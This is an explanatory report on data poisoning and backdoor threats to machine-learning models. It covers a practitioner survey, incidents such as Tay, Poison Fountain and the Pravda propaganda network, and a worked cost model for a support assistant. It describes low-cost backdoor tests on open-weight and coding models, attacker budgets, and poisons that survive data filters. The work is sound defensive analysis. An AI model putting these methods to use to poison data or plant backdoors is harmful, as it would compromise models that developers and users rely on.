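Measurements of the open web reveal little about companies that train on their own data, because outsiders can rarely inspect it. For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2024), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues recruited 271 practitioners who work with such data. Recruitment ran from April to July 2023, and each participant answered an anonymous questionnaire about one AI project. About half had models in production.

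### Access to training data

71.6% of respondents said that third parties had no access to their training data, and 6.6% said that the data was open to them. The others restricted access or didn't answer. Only 4.7% of respondents allowed outsiders access to both the training data and the model's inputs, which a backdoor attack requires. That is about 13 people, so the true share could be from about 3% to 8% even if the sample had been random. Access to training data was the main obstacle for attackers, since 39.5% of respondents let outsiders query the model.

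The question about access did not distinguish reading the data from changing it, so the 6.6% could be too low or too high as an estimate of the share of projects an outsider could poison. A company whose spam filter retrains on incoming mail might answer that its training data is closed, although anyone can add to it by sending an email. A company that publishes its dataset might answer that the data is open, although no outsider can alter the company's own copy.

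Many of the closed datasets also contained public data, which an attacker could poison at its source. Among respondents with closed training data, 47.1% used no public data, but at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from public sources such as the internet, and about 17% took more than half.

### Research budgets and public data

Grosse and colleagues compared these answers with the poisoning budgets in published attacks, using counts from *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, which Grosse co-wrote. In 13 of the 16 poisoning papers counted there, the attacks altered 10% to 30% of the training data, and in the other three they altered more. The table includes one further paper with a small budget.

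| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that alter this share | Backdoor papers that alter this share | Respondents who take this share from public sources (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3 |
| 10% to 30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7 |
| Less than 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4 |
| None | – | – | 30.3 |
| No answer | – | – | 20.7 |

The last column adds up to more than 100% because its first two figures are upper limits. Grosse and colleagues estimated them because the answer options did not match the ranges in the research papers. They conclude that many researchers study a setting that is rare in practice, because most companies take either a large share of their data or none of it from public sources.

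The wording of the questionnaire may have produced part of this gap. Respondents could choose "10%-15%" or "25%-50%", but nothing in between. The options left out half of the 10% to 30% range, so someone who took 20% of their data from the web had no correct answer.

The number of respondents within that range also misses some of the companies an attack could affect, because an attacker who has to alter 10% of the data could succeed where 60% of it is public. About 29% of respondents remain after excluding those who gave no answer, used no public data or used less than 10%. That figure includes those who didn't know. Grosse and colleagues make the same point about smaller budgets. Only 20.4% of respondents took less than 10% of their data from public sources, but an attack that alters 5% could apply to 40.6%, because it also works where the public share is larger.

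Even 29% is probably far too high for a single outsider. To alter 10% of a dataset that is half public, an attacker must control a fifth of the public part, but $60 a year could buy expired domains holding only 0.01% of two large image datasets. The survey therefore supports the view that budgets of 10% to 30% favour the attacker, but mainly because one attacker rarely controls much public data, not because few companies fall in that range.

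The papers in the comparison mostly concern image recognition. The criticism doesn't apply to later attacks on language models such as the one by Souly and colleagues, who planted a backdoor with far less than 1% of the training tokens.

### Models from third parties

Some of the survey's findings suggest that companies are more exposed than the figures on data access imply. Almost half of the respondents (48.1%) fine-tuned models that someone else had trained, and only 24.3% used no third-party models at all. An attacker who poisons the original model doesn't need access to the company's data. Fine-tuning third-party models was more common among respondents than in the research, where 12 of the 32 backdoor papers studied it. However, the survey doesn't distinguish between models from large developers and those from anonymous uploaders.

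Companies with less experience of AI tended to take more of their training data from public sources, as did less experienced practitioners, but both correlations were weak (−0.24 and −0.23). Knowledge of AI security was not significantly related to any of the access arrangements, so there is no sign that companies had restricted access to their data because their staff knew about poisoning.

More than half of the respondents worked with inputs that had 10 to 1,000 features (separate values, such as the columns of a table). Datasets of large images, such as ImageNet, were uncommon. Grosse and colleagues point out that researchers have not studied in depth how security changes when a dataset has few features but very many samples. Success rates from image experiments may therefore be a poor guide for many of these projects, whatever access the attacker has.

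### Limits of the survey

The respondents could report only the routes into their systems that they knew about, and Grosse and colleagues warn that the real threat may be greater. Earlier surveys found that practitioners were only slightly or moderately concerned about attacks on AI, which Grosse and colleagues suggest may reflect how little access companies give to outsiders. Another possible reason is that practitioners don't notice attacks. The questionnaire asked respondents how likely they were to notice one, on a scale from 1 to 100, but the researchers did not use the answers because they centred on 50 in a way that suggested guessing.

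Recruitment may also have affected the results. Grosse and colleagues found participants through personal contacts, LinkedIn, Twitter and online communities for AI practitioners, including one devoted to machine-learning security. They did not pay participants, many of whom took part because the topic interested them. About three quarters of the employers were headquartered in Europe or North America. The paper gives a margin of error of about six percentage points, which accounts only for chance variation in a random sample and not for the effect of who chose to respond.

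Respondents with several projects picked one, "for example your favorite". A small prototype and a product with millions of users therefore count equally, so the 71.6% is not the share of AI use that is safe from outsiders. Grosse and colleagues also excluded people who worked only with products such as ChatGPT. The results are most informative about companies that trained or adapted their own models in mid-2023, and much less informative about developers of large language models or the many businesses that now rely on those models.

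### Tay and false search answers

Reported incidents can show what attackers did, although many reports don't distinguish poisoned training data from other kinds of manipulation. People often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016, as an early case of data poisoning. Microsoft said Tay would learn from its conversations. The company withdrew it within a day because it was posting racist and other offensive messages, and blamed a coordinated attack by a group of users.

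The users who got the chatbot Tay to post offensive messages only needed to be able to message it, and the harm was public. It is less clear whether they changed its training data. Some of the offensive posts were text that users had told Tay to repeat, which requires no learning. The incident shows that releasing a chatbot that anyone can influence is risky, but it is weak evidence about how easily outsiders can poison a model through training.

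The same doubt applies to recent incidents with chatbots that search the web. Schneier on Security's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes the case of a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a false article that ranked technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs and put the journalist first. Within 24 hours, Google's Gemini app was repeating the claim.

The speed suggests that the chatbot found the article through live search, despite the title of the blog post. Such a system looks up web pages while answering a question and adds their text to the prompt. The model's weights don't change, so the false answer should disappear once the system stops retrieving the page. Poison in the training data would remain in the model. One way to tell the two apart is to ask the same question with web search switched off.

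AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group that tries to feed false information to language models. The article reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that President Trump had died of rabies. The attackers needed only public posts, and the false summary caused real but brief harm. However, because the error appeared in a search summary, it does not show that anyone's training data had changed.

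These incidents are still a security problem, and manipulating search results may be easier than poisoning a model. But we can't use the incidents to confirm a success rate from a poisoning experiment, because the attacker skips the steps that make poisoning difficult. The false page doesn't have to pass the filters for training data, influence the model despite billions of other documents, or keep that influence through later training.

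### Poison Fountain

The Poison Fountain campaign, which began in January 2026, targets training data. Landymore (2026) reports in *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* that the organisers ask website owners to hide links that lead AI companies' crawlers to a nearly endless supply of faulty data. On the project's website, its members say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" because they consider these a threat to humanity.

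A source told the technology news site The Register that the members work for major US AI companies. If so, they might have far more access to training data than an outsider, but the campaign's published method doesn't use that access. Anyone with a website can take part. The attackers don't control whether a crawler follows the links or which data the developer keeps.

Some of the material has reached Common Crawl. However, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues traced only one page into a finished training dataset, and that page came from a different tool. Nobody has shown that the campaign has made any model worse.

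The archive held 564 documents from Poison Fountain and two crawler traps. This number is not comparable to the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor, because Poison Fountain is a form of indiscriminate poisoning, which spreads many different errors in the hope of lowering quality in general. A few hundred faulty documents among billions are unlikely to lower general quality noticeably.

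Zhang, Jiang and colleagues also tried to measure how many people take part in such campaigns. They collected 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities, written between November 2022 and June 2026, and used a language model to pick out those that discussed specific actions or tools against AI. Of the 3,312 posts it found, only 151 (4.6%) were about data poisoning.

That share depends on how the researchers classified Nightshade, a tool that alters artists' images to corrupt image generators trained on them. The researchers put most posts about Nightshade under "image cloaking", which mainly covers tools that protect artists' work from imitation. There were 465 mentions of Nightshade and 64 of Poison Fountain. If every mention of Nightshade counted as data poisoning, the share could be as high as about 19%.

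In communities opposed to AI, 58.8% of the posts about cloaking, poisoning and crawler traps only discussed the tools, 30.7% recommended using one and 7.5% gave instructions, nearly all of them for cloaking. In 57 of 465 discussion threads about nine tools, someone claimed to have deployed one. These claims are unverified, and the nine tools include programs that only detect AI-written text.

Downloads are no better as a measure of attacks. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the five days after its release, but that figure does not show how many altered images they put online or how many of those a developer used. AdNews reports that the Reddit poisoning group gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, but following a group takes one click, so that figure does not show how many of them poisoned any data.

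### Propaganda aimed at chatbots

The largest known effort to put misleading text in front of AI systems is probably the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. *TildeOpen LLM* cites investigations that found more than 190 sites and over 3.6 million articles published in 2024. Investigators believe the main purpose is to influence language models, because the sites seem to make little effort to attract human readers. The paper also cites an audit in which ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their responses.

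The audit came from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, and does not show that the network had poisoned the chatbots' training data. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) lists NewsGuard's work among the investigations that showed how propaganda enters chatbots through web search. A developer can block that route by excluding the network's domains from search results.

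In *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), DFRLab looked for evidence that several propaganda operations had affected model training. Its researchers checked whether Common Crawl had archived the operations' text, then gave the opening sentence of some articles to Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta, to see whether it would reproduce the rest. They chose a base model, which hasn't had the later training that turns it into an assistant, because assistants are less likely to reveal memorised text.

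| Material | In Common Crawl | Reproduced by the model |
|---|---|---|
| English-language Pravda site | 37 pages by November 2024, about 40,000 by November 2025 | Not testable, as most of it is newer than the model's data |
| An article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies in 2023 | Almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages in 2023 | No |
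| News sites of Glassbridge, a pro-China network | Pages without the article text | No |
| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Full text | Almost word for word in at least one case |

The operators of these sites had the same access as any publisher. The Pravda site makes archiving easy by giving crawlers a list of its pages. Glassbridge's news pages load their text only when a browser runs the page's code, so Common Crawl missed the text, just as it missed the advertisements Graf and colleagues looked for.

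The RT result is good evidence that the article or copies of it were in Llama's training data. It isn't evidence of a covert attack, because RT publishes openly and other sites may have reprinted the text. The model also reproduced a press release about a Chinese documentary, but that release had gone out through an ordinary distribution service. DFRLab describes training data as "already compromised", but these examples could equally be the normal result of training on the web, which contains a lot of state media.

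A model can also memorise a text without adopting its claims. A base model continues whatever it is given, so it may complete a false article and an article refuting it equally well. To show harm, researchers would have to find that, without web search, an assistant trained on the text makes the false claim more often than an otherwise identical assistant that wasn't. DFRLab did not run this comparison, and outsiders can't run it on a commercial model.

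DFRLab concludes from the Doppelgänger result that being in Common Crawl does not guarantee being in a model's training data. That is true, but the model's failure to reproduce these articles can't show that Meta excluded them. Models tend to memorise text they have seen many times, and can learn from other text without being able to recite it.

The warning about Pravda is stronger than the evidence supports. DFRLab expects the 40,000 pages to "almost certainly skew" future models' answers on Russian foreign policy. The pages might do so, particularly in languages or on topics with little other text, but a developer's filters may remove these pages. DFRLab also cites the finding about 250 documents and says that only a full retraining can remove harmful content from a model. But that finding concerned gibberish, not political opinions, and ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the effect of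 the biased claims that Graf and colleagues planted.

### Cheap tests on open-weight models

In July 2026, several news outlets reported that a security researcher had poisoned an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download and change. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that the test took about an hour and cost less than $100. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) names the researcher as Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works at the software security company Semgrep. ThreatCluster's *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a summary of news reports, says that ten malicious training examples were enough to make the model run remote code.

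Paxton-Fear had complete control of the model and its fine-tuning and could have used any number of examples, so the ten examples are not a poisoning budget in the usual sense. Hu and colleagues' attacker could only add documents to the pretraining data, and needed at least 50,000 to get a similar behaviour even occasionally.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a similar test in which the attacker had full control of the models. One person with a single graphics processor took between 14 minutes and a few hours to plant a backdoor in each model. The models behaved normally in every other task tested, but all of their outputs contained the malicious code when the chosen condition was met.

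In both tests, the researcher used their own poisoned training data, and there are no reports of harm to anyone outside the test. The tests show that producing a backdoored model takes few resources, but not how many people would download it, trust it with important work and meet the condition that activates the backdoor. If the victim fine-tunes the model first, the backdoor also has to survive that training.

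Nearly half of the respondents in the practitioner survey fine-tuned other people's models, so this route is hard to dismiss. Microsoft's security researchers also treat it as a serious risk. In *Trained to betray*, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) discuss how poisoned datasets and checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make coding agents run an attacker's commands. An experiment that gives the attacker full control of training may be quite realistic for a company that downloads models from strangers, but it greatly overstates what an outsider can do to a company that trains its own model on filtered web text.

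### Why incidents do not give a success rate

One confirmed incident is enough to prove that an attack route exists. To calculate how often attacks along that route succeed, researchers also need to know how many attempts failed and how many successes nobody reported. Roughly,

reported successes = attempts × success rate × share of successes that someone detects and reports.

Only the left-hand side is known. Suppose there are five reported successes:

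| Attempts | Share of successes reported | Implied successes | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50% | 10 | 20% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 10 | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 500 | 0.5% |

The same five reports fit all three rows. Even a correct success rate would not be enough to estimate how likely a particular company is to suffer an attack, because that also depends on how many attackers target it.

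Incident records leave out undetected attacks, and this probably affects some kinds of poisoning more than others. Tay's offensive posts were visible to anyone, but the victim of a backdoor may never find it, or may mistake a faulty output for an ordinary error. Companies may also keep an attack secret to protect their reputation. The lack of confirmed backdoor attacks on major commercial models is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has attempted one.

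Publicity distorts the record in other ways. Campaigners want attention, and security companies benefit when people worry about new threats. A test in which a model resists poisoning is less likely to make the news than one in which it fails within an hour. Reports also describe false search answers as poisoning, which adds cases that never involved training. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, from August 2026, describes the movement as growing, and such coverage may encourage people to join.

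Publicity mostly adds visible events to lists of incidents, such as campaigns and chatbots' false answers, while missed detection mostly keeps out quiet ones, such as backdoors. The two distortions do not cancel out, because a list can exaggerate the importance of visible attacks and also understate that of quiet ones.

A systematic search, like the one in which Carlini and colleagues found no sign of an attack through expired domains, is more informative because the number of cases checked is known. Researchers could search for backdoors in a similar way by testing a random sample of public models. They would also have to plant backdoors in some models to measure what share the test finds. If the test found half of the planted backdoors and none in 100 randomly chosen models, the share of public models with a similar backdoor would be below about 6%, at the 95% confidence level.

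## Choosing a threat model for a production system

A company that wants to know whether poisoning threatens its product can assume the strongest attacker imaginable or the kind it is likely to face. Security researchers have long disagreed about which is better. Most of the dispute concerns adversarial examples, inputs designed to fool a trained model, but the main arguments also apply to poisoning.

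### The case for assuming the worst

Cryptographers follow Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should remain secure even if its enemies know how it works. A company that relies on secrecy can lose it through an ordinary mistake. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe how a badly configured web service let anyone obtain a facial recognition service's training data and code. Many developers also start from public models, so an attacker can study the original weights without stealing anything.

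Attacks also improve. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine adversarial-example defences that a leading conference had accepted that year, and got around seven. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 published defences that turned out to be weaker than reported. Poisoning calls for further caution, because a company that finds a hole in its data filters can't repair a model it has already trained just by improving the filters.

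Beliefs about what attackers can get hold of may be wrong too. Anyone could cheaply gain control over part of a web-scale dataset by buying expired domains, even though that kind of access sounds rare. Wrongly dismissing an attacker as unrealistic leaves a company exposed, while overestimating what an attacker can do may only waste some money.

### The case for realistic attackers

Most companies have little to spend on this problem, so wasted money matters. In a survey that Raff and colleagues cite, only six of 28 companies were ready to assign staff to building robust models, which attackers cannot easily fool. Training a model to resist adversarial examples can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation, and usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary inputs.

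Raff and colleagues use a simple formula to show when the lost accuracy is worth it. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, p the share of predictions that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model gives up. If an ordinary error and a successful attack cost the same, the robust model is better only when

z < A × p.

If a model has 95% accuracy and attackers target 1% of its predictions, a robust version can lose at most 0.95 percentage points of accuracy and still be worth using. This limit leaves out the cost of training, which makes robustness even harder to justify.

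They conclude that poisoning is an unrealistic or impractical threat to the average firm, whatever the attacker knows. This conclusion depends on their own judgement that the probability of an attack is about zero. They looked for real cases of poisoning by attackers with limited knowledge and found none, but victims may not notice such attacks. The formula also fits poisoning badly, because a poisoned model can give wrong answers to ordinary customers whose questions are not attacks.

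As a cheaper protection, Raff and colleagues recommend digitally signing every item together with its label. Like a hash, the signature reveals any later change. They accept that an attacker could still tamper with the source or get a job as a labeller, and that a threat the average firm can ignore may be real for a particular firm.

Gilmer and colleagues give a different reason to use realistic threat models, which is that attackers take the easiest route. Someone who wants to make a self-driving car crash could knock over a stop sign, which takes no expertise and works against every model. Researchers had often justified their defences with the example of an attacker who instead subtly alters the sign so that the car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues therefore ask researchers who claim to improve security to name at least one real system that their threat model describes. Attackers may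 also have an easier route than poisoning. Someone who wants a chatbot to repeat a false claim may only need to publish a page that the chatbot finds through live search.

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers on attacks and defences from four leading security conferences. Of these, 27% never mentioned cost. Those that did often counted only an attack's queries to the model, which can be misleading. In a contest to fool a phishing detector, the winning team used 320 queries but submitted its solution last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Query counts left out the attackers' time and expertise, and a count of poisoned items can do the same.

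Some evidence suggests that real attackers prefer simple methods. Apruzzese and colleagues obtained about 9,000 pages that a security company's phishing detector had been uncertain about. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the others used decades-old tricks. However, these were attacks on a finished model, and the company could study only pages that its detector had flagged as doubtful. In slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot prove it (yet)" in answer to whether real attackers use sophisticated methods.

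A success rate can also mislead when a report omits the access the attack required. Raff and colleagues cite an evaluation in which attackers who knew everything succeeded 100% of the time, while those with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time. A manager who sees only the 100% figure may spend the budget on the wrong problem.

### Testing a defence and estimating a risk

Stating what an evaluation is for resolves much of the disagreement over threat models. A test of a defence should grant the attacker full knowledge, because the tester wants to know whether any attacker could get past it, including one who has studied it. To estimate how often attacks will succeed and how much they will cost, evaluators should instead assume only the powers that real attackers can get.

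To some extent, researchers on both sides of the debate see a use for both worst-case and realistic threat models. Cinà and colleagues criticise unrealistic threat models but still find white-box attacks helpful for evaluating defences. Apruzzese and colleagues consider it appropriate for researchers to assume that the attacker has perfect knowledge, and reasonable for companies to deal with more common threats first. Huang and colleagues, quoted by Gilmer and colleagues, say that designers should assume they can keep very little secret, but that a model that gives the attacker unrealistic information may be "overly pessimistic".

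Researchers still disagree about defences that work only against attackers with limited knowledge. Apruzzese and colleagues think these defences are worth developing because such attackers are the more likely threat. Critics reply that the defences violate Kerckhoffs's principle. Which side is right in a particular case depends on how hard it would be for an attacker to get the missing knowledge, and how long it would stay that hard.

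Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, suggests a way to combine the two kinds of result. It is usually too optimistic to assume that an attacker is never present and too pessimistic to assume that one always is. If a defence costs c points of accuracy on normal inputs and gains g points on attacked ones, it is worth having when the share of inputs that are attacks exceeds

c / (c + g).

A defence that loses one point of accuracy on clean inputs and gains 13 on attacked ones breaks even when about 7.1% of inputs are attacks. Gilmer and colleagues report the same break-even share for a real defence against adversarial examples. The company can take the gain from the worst-case experiment, but it has to find out from its own system how common attacks are.

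### Listing the data sources

Suppose a software company fine-tunes a support assistant once a year on 20,000 examples (the figures in this example are invented). The examples come from its public user forum, customers' corrections to the assistant's answers, staff, and an outside labelling firm. The company worries that a fraudster will try to make the assistant give out a false support number when customers ask for a refund. It counts an attack as successful if the fine-tuned assistant does this in at least 5% of such conversations, and estimates that a successful attack would cost it $500,000.

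The company should start by listing its data sources and who can write to each. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend specifying the type of access to every component of the system, because the word "access" alone doesn't distinguish reading from writing. Anyone can read the company's forum, for instance, but only account holders can add to the training data through it.

Official taxonomies can help the company find attack routes it has overlooked. NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), classifies attacks by the stage of the model's life and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. ATLAS, a public catalogue maintained by the American research organisation MITRE, describes particular techniques for attacking AI systems. Its entry *Poison Training Data* covers attackers who change data or labels, either through a supplier or after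 breaking into the system. *Publish Poisoned Datasets* covers tampered datasets that attackers release publicly, and *Data* states that an attacker can alter labels at an outside labelling service. The definitions don't include prices or success rates, so the company has to supply its own.

| Source | Examples used | Who can add to it | Cost of one attempt | Chance of inclusion | Cost per included example |
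|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public forum | 12,000 | Anyone with an account | $2 | 2% | $100 |
| Customer feedback | 6,000 | Paying customers | $5 | 4% | $125 |
| Staff and labelling firm | 2,000 | 15 people | Almost nothing | Nearly 100% | Almost nothing |

The last column is the cost of an attempt divided by the chance of inclusion. It puts routes with different obstacles on the same scale. Forum posts are less likely than feedback to reach the training set, but an outsider would still choose the forum because each included example costs less.

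Attackers can also go through the company's base model, which someone else trained. MITRE's *Poison AI Model* covers attackers who alter a model's weights or interfere with its training. The company's data filters cannot detect this, so the company has to consider the model's supplier separately and test the model itself.

### Setting the attacker's budget and knowledge

In *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, Cinà and colleagues recommend making threat models more realistic by limiting what the attacker knows and how much training data the attacker can alter. They also call for stealthier attacks, tests on real applications and attackers who adapt to a defender. The limits tend to lower the measured success rate, while stealth and adaptation tend to raise it, so a researcher who applies only the limits tests a weak attacker who neither hides nor adapts.

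The attacker's costs are a firmer basis for the poisoning budget than a percentage chosen in advance. At $2 per post, an outsider with $2,000 can pay for 1,000 forum posts. About 20 of them reach the training set, where they make up 0.1% of the 20,000 examples. The company should record both the count and the fraction. It should also include the attacker's working time in the cost, as the $2 figure does here.

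The threat model should assume that the attacker knows whatever is public or possible to learn. Here, an outsider can read the forum, guess which public model the company started from, and query the released assistant. The outsider doesn't see the code that selects training examples, but may learn something about it by comparing each year's assistant with the last. An insider may know everything, including that code.

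"White-box" and "black-box" are poor substitutes for a list of what the attacker knows, because papers use the terms inconsistently. Apruzzese and colleagues found one paper that used "white-box" for an attacker without the training data, while another called almost the same attacker "gray-box". They recommend stating whether the attacker's knowledge of each component is perfect, limited or zero.

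The company can then exclude attacks that need powers the outsider lacks. *FRAME* (2025), a framework for assessing risks to machine-learning systems, has a table listing the access and knowledge that different types of poisoning attack require. For example, the fraudster cannot type a backdoor's trigger into other customers' conversations, so the company tests an attack that works on ordinary refund questions.

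### Running the whole pipeline

The company next measures the 2% inclusion rate by passing harmless test posts through its real selection process and filters. Someone who knows how the filters work should write the test posts. If one filter removes duplicates, for example, a tester who submits 1,000 copies of the same post would find that almost none get through, but a fraudster who knows about the filter would write different posts.

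To measure the effect, the company fine-tunes its model repeatedly with different numbers of poisoned examples, then applies the same further training that its real assistant receives.

| Poisoned examples | Share of the training set | Success rate right after fine-tuning | Success rate after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.1% | 15% | 4% |
| 40 | 0.2% | 45% | 20% |
| 100 | 0.5% | 85% | 60% |
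| 200 | 1% | 95% | 80% |

A curve of attack success against the attacker's budget is more useful than one success rate, because readers who disagree about the budget can look up the result for the one they assume. Apruzzese and colleagues praise a study that began with attackers who didn't know the target system existed, reported that these attackers failed, and then gave them more knowledge and power. *WAPP* (2026) describes a system that learns firewall rules from live web traffic. It first measures when poisoning makes this learning unsafe, then adds a filter for untrusted traffic and measures the effect.

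More training runs give a more precise estimate of the attack's success rate. If one attack succeeds in 20 runs, the true rate could be from about 0.1% to 25%. With four successes in 100 runs, the range narrows to between 1% and 10%. As Chen and colleagues recommend for federated learning, the company should also record how much results vary and whether the poison damages the assistant's ordinary answers.

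Data can be poisoned even if a filter finds nothing. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes a poison that survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. The paper recommends also examining the model's internals and auditing it after training.

### Three estimates for the same company

In the favourable test, the attacker puts 200 poisoned examples straight into the training set, and the company measures success before any later training. If managers treat the resulting 95% success rate as the yearly chance of a successful attack, they calculate an expected loss of $475,000 a year.

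For the other two attackers, the company multiplies the chance of an attempt by the chance that it works and by the $500,000 loss. It guesses that each year there is a 10% chance that an outsider tries this attack and a 1% chance that somebody on the staff or at the labelling firm does. The insider can add 200 examples that bypass the filters, but the model still receives its later training.

| | Favourable model | Realistic outsider | Insider |
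|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned examples in the training set | 200 | About 20 | 200 |
| Chance of an attempt in a year | Taken as 100% | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the attempt works | 95% | 4% | 80% |
| Chance of a successful attack in a year | 95% | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Expected yearly loss | $475,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |

Suppose the company could pay $10,000 a year for people to check every forum and feedback example that contains contact details, and that this would stop the outsider completely. The review would cost much less than the expected loss under the favourable model, but five times the expected loss from a realistic outsider. The favourable test is still useful for checking how well the review works. If reviewers who don't know which examples are poisoned can find nearly all 200, including ones designed to escape their notice, they should be able to find 20 from an attacker who knows less.

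To see how firm the decision is, the company changes one input at a time:

| Change to the outsider's case | Examples included | Chance that the attempt works | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4% | $2,000 |
| Attempts are twice as likely | 20 | 4% | $4,000 |
| A successful attack costs twice as much | 20 | 4% | $4,000 |
| A post's chance of inclusion doubles to 4% | 40 | 20% | $10,000 |
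| The attacker's budget rises to $10,000 | 100 | 60% | $30,000 |
| A post costs $0.20 instead of $2 | 200 | 80% | $40,000 |

Whether the review is worth buying depends mainly on how many poisoned examples reach the training set. Doubling that number makes the loss five times as large, because the success rate rises steeply between 20 and 40 examples, whereas doubling the chance of an attempt only doubles the loss. The review breaks even at 40 examples, or at a cost to the attacker of $50 per included example. The company would therefore learn more from measuring that cost carefully than from debating how many fraudsters there are.

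It may also be able to raise the cost directly, for instance by using forum posts only from accounts at least a year old. But a control on one route can raise the cost of an attack only to that of the next cheapest route. If forum examples came to cost more than $125 each, the outsider would switch to customer feedback, where $2,000 would still buy 16 examples.

For the insider, the expected loss depends much more on the chance of an attempt than on the size of the poisoning budget. Even if the attack always worked, the expected loss would rise only from $4,000 to $5,000. Suppose that requiring a second person to approve every change to the training set costs $3,000 a year and stops 90% of insider attacks. This saves $3,600 if the chance of an attempt is 1%, but it saves less than it costs if the chance is below about 0.83%. Nobody can estimate such a small probability that precisely, so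 the company might reasonably decide on other grounds, such as whether a second approval would also catch honest mistakes.

### When the attacker is too weak

Assumptions that are too unfavourable to the attacker cause the opposite error, which is that a weak system looks safe. The company's $2,000 budget may be an example. It describes a fraudster with little money, but someone who expects to earn $30,000 from a successful attack would have reason to spend more:

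| Examples bought | Cost | Expected earnings | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $2,000 | $1,200 | −$800 |
| 40 | $4,000 | $6,000 | $2,000 |
| 100 | $10,000 | $18,000 | $8,000 |
| 200 | $20,000 | $24,000 | $4,000 |

This attacker does best by buying 100 examples. At that budget the company's expected loss is $30,000, three times the price of the review. At $2,000 the attack loses money, so a company that tested only that budget might conclude that the attack isn't worth attempting. If a successful attack earned only $10,000, none of the four budgets would be profitable. The company should estimate what the attack is worth to the attacker before it sets the attacker's budget.

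Apruzzese and colleagues also warn against assuming an extremely constrained attacker. An elaborate attack, even one that needs almost no access, isn't a realistic threat if the same attacker could reach the same goal more simply. A company that tests only the elaborate attack can miss a simpler attack.

A threat model can be too generous to the attacker in one respect and too strict in another. Gilmer and colleagues examined a well-known defence for a classifier of handwritten digits. Nobody had broken it under the usual rules, which let the attacker know everything about the model but change each pixel only slightly. When the researchers allowed large changes to the background that left the digit easy to read, the defence failed every time. A cruder attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed no knowledge of the model and a median of six tries.

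Many tests of poisoning defences are similarly narrow. Cinà and colleagues counted around fifty defences tested against backdoors triggered by a patch, but only eleven tested against "semantic" triggers, which are meaningful parts of the input. Researchers had tested only about one sixth of the defences against more than one kind of trigger. Khan and colleagues found that weak attacks are also common in papers on federated defences.

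The order in which the two sides act also matters. Gilmer and colleagues point out that if the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a model to resist them. A defence that passes such a test may fail once attackers respond to it. Cinà and colleagues describe an adaptive attack that placed poisoned points close together so that outlier filters of the kind Steinhardt and colleagues had studied no longer caught them. The few adaptive backdoor attacks in the survey mostly broke the same defences, so the other defences may have survived only because nobody had tried to break them.

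Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking for hardness inversion, a result in which a defence appears to do better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. The best possible attacks would never produce such a result, and checking for it needs no new attack. In the PoisonForge experiments, for example, one version of the attack did worse with 20 poisoned examples than with ten. An attacker with 20 could have used only ten, so unless the difference was chance, the lower success rate understates what that attacker can do.

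Even a well-chosen threat model can become too weak as prices and methods change. The support company's decision would change if the cost of a forum post fell from $2 to below $1, which could easily happen within a year or two if software writes the posts. The company should repeat the estimate before each year's fine-tuning, and sooner if it changes its filters, its base model or the rules for opening a forum account. It also has to check the taxonomies for new attack routes. NIST restructured the generative AI part of its January 2024 guidelines for the final version, and MITRE (2026) last revised ATLAS in May 2026.
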